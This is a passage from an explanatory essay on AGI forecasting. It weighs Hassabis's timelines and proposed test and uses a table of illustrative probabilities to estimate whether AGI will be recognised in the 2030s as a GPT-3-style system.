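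Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to stand between the two sides. In October 2026 he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); the previous December he had said it was five to ten years away. In April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. If developers solve these by adding to language models, the result will be GPT-3-style on the loose reading, but it may not be if they need a new kind of network.

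Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI that a text-only model could take. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. A pass would be very strong evidence for learning from text, but a failure would show little, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

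### The chance that both the date and the system are right

The prediction comes true only if AGI is recognised for the first time in the 2030s and the recognised system is GPT-3-style. The table below shows the product of these two chances, using illustrative numbers. One column uses dates similar to Metaculus's in October 2026, and the other uses dates similar to those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Both columns use a 75% chance that a system recognised in the 2030s is GPT-3-style on the loose reading, and a 2% chance on the strict one.

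| Outcome | With dates like Metaculus's | With dates like the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised before 2030 | 40% | 3% |
| Recognised in the 2030s | 40% | 17% |
| – and GPT-3-style, loose reading | 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% | 0.17 × 0.75 = 13% |
| – and GPT-3-style, strict reading | 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8% | 0.17 × 0.02 = 0.3% |
| Recognised later or never | 20% | 80% |

The 2% is low because developers have little reason to return to pure text prediction and a text-only model can't meet most of the criteria. The 75% is much more debatable. Someone who agrees with LeCun might put it at 20%, which would lower the first column's 30% to 8%. The 75% should probably also depend on the date. A system recognised in 2031 is likely to be closely related to today's models, but by 2039 researchers will have had eight more years to replace them.

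If dates like Metaculus's are right, the prediction would most likely fail because AGI had already been recognised in the 2020s. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November 2026 that experts thought even superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. If dates like the panel's are right, the prediction would most likely fail because the 2030s ended without agreement that AGI had arrived, perhaps because systems still did badly in a few occupations.

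A forecast could also be right about the decade but wrong about which kind of system would be involved. A machine that learned mainly from video and its own actions might talk fluently, learn quickly and make good jokes, and so show all three markers without being a descendant of GPT-3 in any useful sense.

The date of AGI would be debatable if a system was judged long after it was announced. If a developer described a system in 2029 and Metaculus's committee accepted it in 2031, the site would record 2029, but 2031 would be the relevant year for a prediction about recognition.
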